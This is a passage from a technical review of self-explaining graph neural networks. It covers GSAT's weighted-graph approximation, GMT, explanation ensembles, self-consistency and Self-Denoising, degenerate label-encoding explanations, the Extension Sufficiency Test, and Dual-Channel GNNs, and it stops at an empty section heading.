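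Computing F exactly takes one run of the classifier per subgraph, which means 32 runs for methanol's five bonds and over a billion for a molecule with 30 bonds. Models such as GSAT instead run the classifier once on a weighted graph, in which each edge's score multiplies the messages that cross it. This weighted graph is the average of the possible subgraphs, and the classifier's prediction for it generally differs from the average of its predictions for those subgraphs.

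Suppose the edge between u and v has a score of 0.5. In two rounds of message passing, information can travel from u to v and back. Half of the random subgraphs contain the edge, so the round trip has a weight of 1 in those and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.5. On the weighted graph, each crossing multiplies the information's weight by 0.5, so the round trip has a weight of 0.25.

The same thing happens in a whole network. Take a triangle whose three edges all have a score of 0.5, and a linear GNN that counts the two-step walks in a graph. The GNN starts every node at 1, adds up neighbours' values for two rounds, and sums the results.

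| Edges in the random subgraph | Probability | Two-step walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 12 |

The average output is 4.5, but a single run on the weighted graph gives 3. The difference comes entirely from walks that go along an edge and back. A walk over two different edges contributes 0.25 to both outputs, because the edges are kept or dropped independently.

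Chen and colleagues prove that a linear GNN with more than one round of weighted message passing cannot compute F in general. Their printed proof raises each entry of the adjacency matrix to the power k, which describes only walks that cross a single edge k times. Those walks are still enough to make the network's output differ from F, unless other terms happen to cancel the difference. Non-linear steps can make the error larger. If every score is exactly 0 or 1, only one subgraph is possible and the difference disappears, which is one reason the theory is so much simpler when it assumes a hard extractor.

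Chen and colleagues argue that this error also harms the explanations, because the extractor learns from corrections that pass back through a biased prediction. The argument applies to GSAT with the qualification that GSAT uses the scores directly as weights only when it predicts. During training, it draws a softened random subgraph on each pass. Tai, Liu and colleagues point out that this switch creates its own mismatch between training and use.

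### The GMT models

Chen and colleagues propose two versions of a new design, the Graph Multilinear neT (GMT).

GMT-lin applies the scores in only one round of message passing and leaves the other rounds unweighted, so each walk carries a single score. A round trip over an edge with a score of 0.5 correctly counts 0.5, but a walk over two different edges with that score also counts 0.5, and the triangle gives 6 instead of 4.5. GMT-lin in effect replaces the classifier with one whose average prediction agrees with its single run. The unweighted rounds also let messages cross edges with a score of zero, so information from outside the explanation can reach the classifier.

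GMT-sam estimates F by drawing t random subgraphs according to the scores, running the classifier on each, and averaging the outputs. With 100 samples, the standard error of a predicted probability is at most 0.05, however many edges the graph has. Because sampling is slow, Chen and colleagues use it only to train the extractor. They then freeze the extractor and train a new classifier that, like GSAT's, runs once on the weighted graph. The sampling theorem therefore applies to the training stage, not to the finished model.

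The hardest test was Spurious-Motif, a synthetic benchmark with three classes. Each graph combines a motif (a cycle, a "house" or a "crane"), which determines the label, with a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). In training, each motif usually appears with one particular base, so a model can predict well from the base alone, but in the test graphs the base is independent of the motif. The table gives results for one underlying GNN, with edge ranking scored so that 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

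| Training graphs with the matching base | Edge ranking: GSAT, GMT-lin, GMT-sam | Accuracy (%): GSAT, GMT-lin, GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.5, 76.1, 85.5 | 47.5, 47.7, 60.1 |
| 70% | 73.0, 76.5, 84.7 | 43.6, 53.1, 54.3 |
| 90% | 65.3, 80.6, 73.5 | 45.4, 46.2, 55.8 |

GMT-sam's gains are large in the first two rows. The third is less certain because a second table in the same paper gives GSAT's edge ranking there as 73.0, almost equal to GMT-sam's 73.5. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) also measured a higher figure for GSAT, 72.0, in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*.

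Most of the gain in accuracy depends on the retrained classifier. At 50%, GMT-sam reached 46.9% with its original classifier, about the same as GSAT, and 60.1% with the retrained one. Retraining GSAT's classifier in the same way did not help (46.5%). This suggests that sampling produced a better extractor, but that the classifier had to be retrained to benefit from it. The gains were smaller on ordinary benchmarks. GMT-sam scored 77.2 to GSAT's 76.1 on molecules that may inhibit HIV, and 96.5% to 96.2% on handwritten digits. Training GMT-sam on the digits took about six hours, similar to DIR.

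Chen and colleagues also measured what they call counterfactual fidelity by replacing a model's scores with random ones of similar mean and spread and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed. The change should be large if the prediction depends on which edges have high scores. On two datasets, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a model that averages over samples.

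The theory behind this measure has a gap. Chen and colleagues define a good approximation of F as one that is close to the true label probabilities, and prove that such a model must respond differently to graphs whose true labels differ. But their sampling theorem only bounds the distance to F, and F can be wrong about the labels. The measured difference is therefore better evidence for GMT than the proof is.

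GMT keeps GSAT's penalty on the scores, so with a hard extractor its ideal explanations are still minimal. GMT changes how a model learns and uses graded scores, but a training run can still give high scores to irrelevant edges.

### Extra edges and disagreement between runs

Training the same self-explaining GNN twice on the same data, with only the random seed changed, can produce substantially different explanations. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) investigates why. The released code trains each model ten times on one synthetic and three molecular datasets. It measures disagreement between runs by structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges on which two graphs differ, and scores edge ranking against annotated explanations.

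They conclude that the main cause is redundancy, meaning that explanations contain edges the prediction does not need. The penalty on the scores should remove these edges, but it is often too weak, for two reasons.

The patterns that matter vary in size from graph to graph, but the same penalty weight applies to all of them. Of the groups that Miao and colleagues mention, a chlorine atom needs only one bond, while C₁₀H₉ needs at least 18 to hold its 19 atoms together. A penalty weak enough to let the model keep all 18 also lets it keep 17 unnecessary bonds in a molecule where only the chlorine matters. Molecules may also contain several relevant groups in different places, which widens the range further.

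The other reason is that researchers usually choose the penalty weight by accuracy on held-out data. This favours penalties that are too weak over ones that are too strong, because dropping a necessary edge lowers accuracy, while keeping an unnecessary one often doesn't. In the SMGNN experiment described earlier, accuracy barely changed across the weaker penalties, so it gave little reason to prefer a stricter one.

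When an explanation has room for more edges than the prediction requires, different training runs tend to produce similar scores for the motif, because the prediction depends on it, but different scores for the other edges. This does not contradict the theorem on minimal explanations, since trained models need not reach the lowest possible loss.

Some explanations are redundant enough to be almost useless. The clearest case is a graph attention network (GAT), which learns edge weights from the classification loss alone. On Mutagenicity, a larger set of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, Tai, Liu and colleagues found that GAT's average edge score was 0.89, compared with 0.21 for SMGNN. Yet GAT did better on a common measure of sufficiency, because an explanation that contains nearly the whole graph will nearly always preserve the predicted label. When each model received its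 own explanation as input, the label changed for 0.4% of graphs with GAT and 1.7% with SMGNN.

The 2025 paper's remedy is Explanation Ensemble, which combines the scores of several independently trained models. Suppose five models all score an O–H bond 0.95, but one scores an irrelevant C–H bond 0.90 while the other four score it 0.10. The averages are 0.95 and 0.26, so the accidental high score no longer stands out. In later experiments on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset where one of two motifs determines the label, combining five models raised accuracy from 95.5% to 100% for SMGNN and from 91.9% to 98.1% for CAL, a model based on causal inference.

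Averaging removes only errors that differ between runs. If every run highlights the same irrelevant edge, perhaps because it usually appears alongside the motif, the average will keep it. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation as a single model. And none of the five classifiers used the combined scores, which makes it hard to test whether those scores are faithful. A follow-up by Tai, Zhou and colleagues, *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trains a single model to reproduce the ensemble's consensus, so that one model again supplies both the explanation and the prediction.

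### When a model re-explains its own explanation

Scores can also be unstable within a single trained model. Suppose the extractor selects R from G and then receives R as a new input. If R contains what matters, the extractor should select all of R again, so that e(R) = e(G). Often it does not, and it may drop edges it had selected or raise the scores of others. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call this self-inconsistency in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*. For graded scores, they measure it as the difference between the two sets of scores.

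In tests of SMGNN and GSAT on four datasets with annotated explanations, the scores changed mainly for edges outside the annotated motif and stayed stable for edges inside it. The disagreement between runs follows the same pattern, which suggests that redundancy contributes to both.

Self-consistency is also related to faithfulness. If e(R) = e(G), the classifier receives the same subgraph both times, so

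f(R) = g(e(R)) = g(e(G)) = f(G),

and the explanation preserves the label. The project page by Tai and colleagues prints the implication in the other direction, from a preserved label to a preserved explanation, but this does not hold in general. A model could select the C–O and O–H bonds from methanol, then select only the O–H bond when it receives those two, and return the same label each time. The direction that does hold is the useful one for training, because it means that making explanations consistent also makes them preserve the label.

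The proposed training method starts from an ordinary trained model and freezes the network that computes the node vectors. It then trains the rest of the extractor and the classifier with an extra loss, |R₁ − R₂|, where R₁ and R₂ are the explanations from the first and second passes. In a case study of five SMGNN models, this made the explanations more similar across runs and closer to the human annotations.

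However, a model can be perfectly consistent by selecting everything. When Tai, Liu and colleagues applied this training to GAT on Mutagenicity, the result was close to that extreme:

| Version of GAT | Average score | Edge ranking | Labels changed by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.89 | 91.7 | 0.4% |
| with consistency training | 1.00 | 81.8 | 0.0% |
| with consistency training and a size penalty | 0.10 | 98.3 | 0.6% |

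In the second row, the explanation preserves every label but gives almost no information about which edges matter. Consistency training is useful only alongside a penalty that keeps explanations small. With that penalty, it can improve explanations substantially. On Benzene, a dataset of molecules, SMGNN's edge-ranking score rose from 84.4 to 90.1.

### Why the scores change

In a May 2026 paper, Tai, Liu and colleagues begin their explanation of self-inconsistency with message passing. An extractor computes an edge's score from the vectors of its two end nodes, and those vectors depend on the nodes' neighbours. Weighting the edges by the first-pass scores changes the messages, so the second pass can produce different scores even though the network is the same.

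Methanol shows how uneven this effect can be. After one round in the simplified network that only adds, the oxygen's vector is (1, 1, 1) and the carbon's is (1, 3, 1), with entries in the order carbon, hydrogen, oxygen. Suppose the first pass scores the O–H bond 0.95, the C–O bond 0.70 and each C–H bond 0.10. On the second pass, the oxygen's vector is (0.70, 0.95, 1), which is fairly close to its earlier one. The carbon's is (1, 0.30, 0.70), with nine tenths of the signal from its hydrogens lost. The C–H scores now depend on a very different carbon vector.

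This explains how scores can change, but not why important edges usually keep theirs. To explain this, Tai, Liu and colleagues hypothesize that training sorts edges into three groups according to their latent signals. Some edges have a positive signal that keeps their scores high in any surroundings, some have a negative signal that keeps their scores low, and the rest have no signal, so their scores depend on their surroundings. Motif edges should have positive signals because the prediction depends on them, while irrelevant edges could fall into any group.

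The penalty affects how many edges belong to each group because it limits the total score the model can assign. Take a graph with 20 edges, of which five form the motif and need a score of 1 each. A budget of 12 leaves 7 for the other 15 edges, an average of 0.47, so many of them can drift with little penalty. A budget of 6 leaves an average of only 0.07, so the model has to push nearly all of them firmly towards zero. A budget of 4 is too small to give all five motif edges a score of 1.

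Tai, Liu and colleagues formalise this with a condition under which the scores fit the budget with probability q. The condition is loose because, for any q above 0.8, it allows more than 1 for every edge without a signal, although no score can exceed 1. The arithmetic above supports the qualitative point about as well as the condition does.

The experimental support comes from SMGNN on BA-2Motifs. For each edge, the experiment compared the change in its score between passes with the average change in its neighbours' scores. A strong correlation suggests that the edge's score depends on its surroundings. Under weak penalties, the correlation was higher for irrelevant edges than for motif edges. As the penalty grew, the correlation for motif edges rose too, and at β = 1 it could exceed that for irrelevant edges. Accuracy also fell to 81% at β = 1, from 95–97% under weak penalties, as one would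 expect if the penalty stopped the model from keeping the whole motif. Very strong penalties can also produce explanations that hide the real reason for a label.

These results fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. Nobody has located the signals inside a network, and the three groups are inferred from how the scores behave. Tai, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove the cause.

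### Using the instability to correct scores

Whatever its cause, the instability helps to identify irrelevant edges. Self-Denoising, the method that Tai, Liu and colleagues propose, runs the model a second time on its own explanation and lowers the score of every edge that changed:

new score = max(0, (1 − η·|m₁ − m₂|) · m₁).

m₁ and m₂ are the edge's scores on the first and second passes, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.90 and then 0.40, while a motif edge scores 0.85 and then 0.84. The first pass ranks them in the wrong order. With η = 1, the irrelevant edge's score falls to 0.45 and the motif edge's only to 0.84, which corrects the ranking. In this example, any η above about 0.11 corrects it.

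They tested the correction on GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT, using four datasets and ten trained copies of each model. Edge ranking improved in all 16 combinations with the main underlying GNN, by up to 3.9 points. The largest gains were on Benzene, where GAT rose from 83.5 to 87.4 and GSAT from 90.7 to 92.2. On the other datasets, the models often ranked edges almost perfectly already, and GSAT on Mutagenicity went only from 99.0 to 99.1. The extra pass adds 4–6% to the running time, far less than an ensemble does. Applying Self-Denoising to each model before combining them worked better than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

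An explanation can rank edges well and still fail to preserve the label. With GraphSAGE as the underlying GNN, SMGNN scored 99.7 for edge ranking on BA-2Motifs, yet giving the model its own explanation changed the label of 28% of graphs. After Self-Denoising, the ranking score was 99.8 and the label changed for 30% of graphs. Tai, Liu and colleagues attribute such results partly to the unfamiliar edge weights that the correction creates, so they also trained the classifier on the corrected explanations for ten more passes through the data. This raised accuracy by up to eight points in 15 of the 16 main combinations (GSAT on BA-2Motifs was already at 100%), although some of that gain may come from the additional training. For SMGNN with GraphSAGE on BA-2Motifs, accuracy rose to 99.9%, but the explanation still changed the label of 33% of graphs.

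Cai and colleagues apply a similar idea repeatedly. Their method feeds GSAT's scores back into its extractor for several rounds and multiplies each new score by the previous one, so a score can never rise. On Spurious-Motif with a 90% match between motif and base, this improved edge ranking from 72.0 to 80.5 without retraining. Accuracy did not improve with the same underlying GNN (44.2% before and 44.0% after). More generally, accuracy tended to rise over the first few rounds and then decline slightly, and the best number of rounds was higher when the misleading base was more common in training.

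All these evaluations of edge ranking use annotated motifs as the correct answer. They show that stable edges tend to be the ones people expect. But a model that learned to rely on the base instead of the motif could also assign stable scores to the base, and a correction based on stability would then reinforce the wrong explanation.

### Stable explanations can still be ambiguous

Unstable scores are a different problem from the ambiguity that Azzolin and colleagues proved for minimal explanations. An extractor that always returns minimal explanations is perfectly self-consistent. If R is a minimal explanation, every smaller part of R gets a different label, so the only minimal explanation of R is R itself, and the extractor must select it again. But a model that follows the edge rule and one that follows the isolation rule can both return methanol's O–H bond on every pass, so the user still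 cannot tell them apart.

This also limits what one can infer when training runs disagree. Suppose five runs learn the edge rule perfectly and each highlights a different bond of methanol. Each explanation has no redundant edges and is stable when the model re-explains it. Averaging them gives every bond a score of 0.2, which hides that any one bond is enough. Five models that follow the isolation rule could produce the same average.

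## Explanations that encode the answer without showing the reason

A minimal explanation can be ambiguous, but in the 2025 paper's theory it still fits the rule. A single blue node, for example, is a graph with more blue nodes than red. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), Azzolin and colleagues proved that several self-explaining GNNs can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations that lack even this connection to the rule. They call an explanation degenerate if it signals the label to the classifier but is unrelated to how the model inferred the label.

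### Signalling with nodes that every graph contains

The main example is RBGV, the dataset on which GSAT highlighted single blue and red nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, both without edges. Because these two nodes are always present, they carry no information about the label.

The green and violet nodes form an anchor set, which is a set of nodes {z_y} with one node for each label y, all of which appear in every graph. An extractor can use these nodes as a code:

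- e(G) = green if G has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and violet if it has more blue nodes;
- g(green) = negative, g(violet) = positive, and g gives each label a probability of 0.5 for anything else.

Suppose a graph has six blue nodes and four red ones. The extractor processes the whole graph and finds that blue nodes outnumber red ones. It then gives the violet node the top score and every other node the lowest. The classifier receives the violet node and correctly returns "positive".

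The violet node appears in both positive and negative graphs, so a user who sees it highlighted beside a correct label may wrongly conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive. The model must have compared the red and blue nodes to be accurate, but the explanation contains none of them. The extractor has already classified the graph, and the classifier only decodes the label from the extractor's choice of node, which a single linear layer can do.

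The code is also arbitrary. If green and violet swap roles in both the extractor and the classifier, the predictions and the loss stay the same. Two equally good models can therefore highlight the same node for opposite labels. Averaging their scores, as Explanation Ensemble does, would give green and violet 0.5 each in every graph.

For this to work, the extractor has to score the green and violet nodes according to what the rest of the graph contains. Ordinary message passing cannot do this in RBGV, because a node without edges receives no messages. The networks in these experiments also give every node a sum over the whole graph in each round, so the colour counts reach the isolated nodes. Restricting nodes to messages from their neighbours would block the code in this dataset, but not one that uses a carbon atom bonded to the rest of a molecule.

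### Why the losses allow it

The theorem covers GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. It assumes that each graph has one true label, that the extractor is hard, and that the explanation contains at least one node. If the data have an anchor set, a model reaches the lowest possible average loss when its extractor selects z_y for every graph with true label y and its classifier maps z_y back to y.

The proof is short for most of these models. The classifier is always right and fully confident, so the cross-entropy is zero. With a hard extractor, the penalties of SMGNN, GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin again depend only on how many nodes the extractor selects. The penalty could be lower than it is for one node only if the extractor selected none, which the assumptions exclude.

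The table compares three explanations for the graph with six blue nodes, four red, one green and one violet. It uses r = 0.3, the value of GSAT's prior in the RBGV experiments.

| Explanation | GSAT penalty | SMGNN size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| the violet node | 1.20 β | 0.08 λ₁ |
| one blue node | 1.20 β | 0.08 λ₁ |
| five blue nodes (a prime implicant of the majority rule) | 6.02 β | 0.42 λ₁ |

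The loss penalizes the violet node and a single blue node equally, so it does not favor the blue one during training. The penalty for all five blue nodes, which would guarantee the label, is five times as large.

CAL needs a separate argument because its loss has no size penalty. It splits each graph into an explanation and a remainder, and its loss has three terms:

1. One classifier should predict the label from the explanation.
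2. A second classifier should give every label the same probability when it receives the remainder.
3. A third should still predict the label after the model adds the remainder of another, randomly chosen graph to the explanation.

The second term is meant to keep the remainder from revealing the label, but it does not rule out the degenerate solution. In that solution, the red and blue nodes are all in the remainder, and the model represents every remainder by a vector of zeros. The second classifier is then maximally uncertain, and adding a remainder to an explanation changes nothing, so all three terms reach zero. The loss is lower when the classifier fails to find the label in the remainder, even if the label is easy to find there.

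### From ambiguous explanations to unrelated ones

The 2025 theorem on minimal explanations concerns almost the same losses, but its explanations always keep the label because Azzolin and colleagues assumed that the classifier g also classifies fragments correctly. An explanation could still fit several rules, but it had to satisfy the true one.

The 2026 theorem drops this assumption. A lone violet node has no blue or red nodes, so its true label is negative, but g maps it to "positive". Training does not correct this error because it only tests whether the whole model labels whole graphs correctly. A fragment can therefore have any meaning, as long as the extractor and classifier use it the same way.

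The two results overlap for the negative label. A lone green node is negative, so the older theorem already allowed it as a minimal explanation. Dropping the assumption extends the problem to labels that no irrelevant node could have on its own.

It also weakens the claim that minimal explanations are enough when a motif decides the label. Suppose NO₂ groups make molecules mutagenic, every molecule contains carbon and hydrogen, and the extractor scores nodes. Highlighting an NO₂ group takes three atoms, but the extractor could instead highlight one carbon atom to signal "mutagenic" and one hydrogen atom to signal "not mutagenic". SMGNN's penalty for this code is a third of its penalty for highlighting the true reason.

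A second theorem extends this result to signals that are subgraphs instead of single nodes, and no signal has to appear in every graph. The theorem requires only that each label has its own group of subgraphs and that every graph with that label contains at least one of them. If the true explanation is at least as large as every signal in its label's group, the degenerate solution's loss is no higher than that of a model that highlights the true explanation. The proof uses only the true explanation's size, so the result also holds for any other explanation one might want the model to give.

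Both theorems show that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training will find them. Neither theorem covers DIR or SUNNY, but DIR can have the same problem in practice if it keeps only a small share of the graph.

One proposed remedy restores the missing assumption by training the classifier on random parts of the input, so that it learns sensible labels for fragments. Azzolin and colleagues object that this is impractical for counting tasks. If a graph has six blue nodes and four red ones, a random part may have more red nodes than blue, but training would still label that part positive.

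### The same failure in text and concept models

Researchers had already found this problem in models that select words from a text and classify the text from those words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that always picks the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. The selection is short, and the classifier can recover the label from the word's position, but the word doesn't explain the label. A selector could also pick a full stop for one label and a comma for the other.

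The paper measured the problem on beer reviews by training a separate classifier on the words the selector left out. If the selected words contain the real reasons, the remaining words should predict the label poorly. The most revealing case was a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses this prediction as an input when choosing words.

| How the model selected words | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
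|---|---|---|
| at random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| with the predicted label as an input | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| the same, with an opponent during training | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the second row, the selected words predict the label almost as well as the full text does (87.1%). But the remaining words predict it better than those left by a random selection, so the selector must have left out many of the words that express an opinion. The opponent in the third row is a classifier trained to predict the label from the remaining words, while the selector is trained to make it fail. CAL's loss lacks this active search. Adding the opponent helped considerably, though 73.6% is still far above chance for two labels.

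In RBGV, such an opponent would easily detect that the violet node is a bad explanation, because it leaves out all the red and blue nodes. But Azzolin and colleagues doubt that the approach is enough for graphs, since DIR uses a similar safeguard and still produced degenerate explanations. The approach also encourages the extractor to include everything that correlates with the label, whether or not the model needs it.

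Concept bottleneck models have a related weakness. They first predict concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then derive the label from those concepts. They can learn "reasoning shortcuts", in which the final label is right but the concepts do not have their intended meanings. In these cases the model's concepts don't match human ones, whereas a degenerate explanation doesn't match the model's own behaviour. The only fully reliable remedy for concept models is to have people label the concepts in detail, but a self-explaining GNN has no predefined concepts to label.

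### The Extension Sufficiency Test

If a highlighted node is only a signal, changes elsewhere in the graph should be able to change the label. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) searches for such changes. It keeps the explanation R, adds back different parts of the graph, and records the largest change in the prediction:

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), taken over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

Here d measures the difference between two predictions. If d only registers a change of label, an EST of zero means that the label stays the same no matter which parts of G are restored. This is condition 2 in the definition of a prime implicant explanation. EST does not check condition 3, which requires that nothing can be dropped from R.

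Azzolin and colleagues prove that a full search would accept every prime implicant explanation. It would also reject every explanation R that doesn't keep the label on its own, because R is one of the graphs G′. They also state that EST rejects minimal explanations, but their proof covers only minimal explanations that are not prime implicants. Under the edge rule, a single edge is both minimal and a prime implicant, and EST accepts it.

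The violet node fails the test. When the model receives it alone, there is no blue majority and no green node for the extractor to select, so the classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5. The experiments count any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as a changed label. The green node alone keeps the negative label, but it fails the test when the nodes added back include more blue than red.

Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether a prime implicant explanation can be degenerate. In their example it can be, if a graph has red nodes but no blue ones. No part of that graph has a blue majority, so the green node keeps the negative label no matter which other parts of the graph are added back. The green node is therefore a prime implicant explanation and passes even a full EST, although the model uses it only to signal the label.

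A full search is impossible for graphs of ordinary size, so in practice EST tests a fixed number of random graphs. To build each one, it keeps every node and edge of R, keeps each other node with probability one half, and then keeps each remaining edge with the same probability. EST uses the largest change because an average could hide one revealing graph among many uninformative ones.

The limited budget matters a great deal on RBGV. Suppose the explanation is the violet node and the graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones. If we consider only which nodes stay, a random draw leaves blue without a majority about 2.8% of the time, so 50 draws have a 76% chance of exposing the explanation. With 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, 50 draws have only a 0.2% chance. Removing all the blue nodes would expose the explanation, but an auditor who does not know the rule has no reason to try that.

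### Testing the tests on known-bad explanations

Earlier studies tested faithfulness metrics against human annotations or against explanations made progressively more random. Neither test shows whether a metric can detect an explanation that is certainly wrong. Someone who controls training can also plant degenerate explanations in a model, and Azzolin and colleagues used such models as a benchmark.

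The benchmark has four datasets: RBGV, MNISTsp (handwritten digits converted to graphs of image patches), Mutagenicity, and SST2P, a version of the film-review sentences with one comma and one full stop added to each graph as isolated nodes. The known-bad explanations highlight green or violet nodes, background patches, carbon or hydrogen atoms, and punctuation, respectively. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if any change outside it alters the label, and a necessity metric rejects it if any change to it leaves the label intact. Each metric had up to 50 attempts per graph. The table gives the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each metric rejected, so higher is better.

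| Test | RBGV | MNISTsp | Mutagenicity | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| delete random edges outside it (RFid−) | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| replace the rest with that of another graph (Suf) | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| delete the explanation (Fid+) | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| randomise the relevance scores (CF) | 50 | 95 | 68 | 37 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

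Each older metric tests only one kind of change, and a model can be insensitive to it. Deleting edges does not change which colour is in the majority. Suf replaces nodes with ones from a graph with the same label, so on RBGV the new nodes usually have the same majority colour as the old ones. Fid− gives the model only the explanation, and the model correctly classifies a lone green node as negative.

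Necessity metrics fail for the more basic reason that the classifier depends on the signal, however irrelevant it is to the task. If we delete the green node from a negative graph, the classifier has nothing to decode and its output becomes uncertain, so the node looks necessary. A lone green node therefore passes both the sufficiency metric (Fid−) and the necessity metric (Fid+), and combining them does not help.

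EST had the highest rejection rate in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and was within five points of the highest in the other five. It still missed about half of the bad explanations on RBGV. With more attempts, its rejection rate for GSAT on RBGV rose to about 65%, while the older metrics either did not improve or levelled off at around 17%.

A metric could also score well by rejecting every explanation. To test for this, Azzolin and colleagues trained models whose explanations contained all the relevant features, such as every blue node in a positive RBGV graph. EST rejected at most 7% of these explanations on average for any combination of model and dataset. Suf rejected between 35% and 93%, so its high scores on MNISTsp and Mutagenicity are weak evidence that it can recognise bad explanations. The test covered only RBGV and MNISTsp, where the relevant features are known.

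False alarms are a greater concern for molecules. EST may give the model half a molecule, and the predicted label may change only because the input is unlike anything in the training data. An auditor cannot distinguish this from a genuine failure without access to the model's internals or the data distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept the risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one.

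### What ordinary training produces

Degenerate explanations also appear without being planted. In the next experiment, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN were trained with their usual losses, using settings chosen to keep explanations small without losing much accuracy. DIR kept between 1% and 10% of each graph. The table shows average accuracy and the percentage of explanations that each test rejected. On two datasets, DIR learned too little for its explanations to be worth testing.

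| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (%) | EST | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp | DIR | 20.0 | – | – | – |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutagenicity | DIR | 53.5 | – | – | – |
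| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The contrast is sharpest on MNISTsp, where SMGNN recognised 86.8% of the digits but EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. The examples from one run highlight background patches instead of the digit, and SMGNN's average score for ranking the digit's patches above the rest was 43.2, below the 50 expected by chance. GSAT was more accurate and scored 82.5 on the same ranking, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. GSAT's explanations contain the whole digit and some background.

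SMGNN's result came from an unusually strong penalty. On both MNISTsp and Mutagenicity, its two penalty weights were 100 times those in an ordinary run, which had reached 89.9% accuracy on MNISTsp. SMGNN's scores on both datasets were sometimes so low that the researchers rescaled them before applying the threshold. These results are good evidence that strongly favoring small explanations can produce degenerate ones, but not that SMGNN's usual settings do.

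Individual runs on RBGV closely resemble the code in the theorem. In one run, DIR highlighted the violet node for negative graphs and roughly one blue node for positive ones. Fid− rejected none of these explanations, while EST rejected 47%. In another run, SMGNN highlighted both green and violet for negative graphs and nothing for positive ones, so an empty explanation was the second signal. On SST2P, a DIR run selected the comma and full stop for negative reviews and often chose common words such as articles for positive ones.

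EST can reject an explanation that is not degenerate. On RBGV, GSAT highlighted single blue or red nodes, which are relevant to the rule but incomplete, and EST rejected 59.3% of its explanations. On Mutagenicity, GSAT and SMGNN often highlighted single carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen atoms, which predict little alone, and SMGNN sometimes gave the same explanation for both labels. This looks like signalling, but nobody knows the full rule for mutagenicity, and some of the rejections may be false alarms caused by broken molecules. Christiansen and colleagues' comparison with random subgraphs of the same size would help show how many.

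Passing EST does not make an explanation informative either. SMGNN passed on SST2P with words that express emotion, as one would hope for film reviews. GSAT had no rejections, but only because it returned the whole graph, leaving nothing outside the explanation to change. EST also fails to detect redundancy in smaller explanations. On RBGV, an explanation containing every blue node of a positive graph would pass with or without the violet node.

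## Adding a rule-based channel to a self-explaining network

EST can reject a bad subgraph, but when the label depends on a rule such as "more blue than red", no small subgraph can replace it. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues therefore proposed Dual-Channel GNNs. These networks run a self-explaining GNN alongside a simple model whose weights people can read as a rule, and they learn how much to rely on each. Ideally, the subgraph then shows the motif and the rule covers the totals.

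### The two channels

A Dual-Channel GNN has the form

f(G) = aggr( f₁(G), f₂(G) ).

The subgraph channel f₁ is an ordinary self-explaining GNN, so f₁(G) = g(e(G)). The rule channel f₂ can be any interpretable model. In the experiments it is a linear model of the summed node features:

f₂(G) = σ( W Σ x_u + b ).

The sum covers every node u in G, W holds the learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The main formula in the paper omits b, but the trained models include it. If the features record only colour, Σ x_u is the number of nodes of each colour. The channel doesn't use the edges. Training penalises large weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

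The weights translate directly into an inequality. With x_r red nodes and x_b blue ones, the channel favours the positive label when

w_r x_r + w_b x_b + b ≥ 0.

If w_r > 0, w_b = −w_r, and b = 0, this simplifies to x_r ≥ x_b, or "at least as many red nodes as blue ones".

The same form can express all four of the earlier rules that had the same minimal explanations on a graph of six blue and four red nodes. The table shows one possible set of weights for each rule.

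| Rule | w_b | w_r | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is a blue node | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| at least half the nodes are blue | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| more blue than red | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| at least 60% of the nodes are blue | 2 | −3 | 0 |

A user who sees the weights can tell these rules apart without comparing explanations across many graphs. The second and third rules disagree only about ties, so they differ only in b. A user who rounds a small b to zero to simplify the rule could confuse them.

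### Joining the channels

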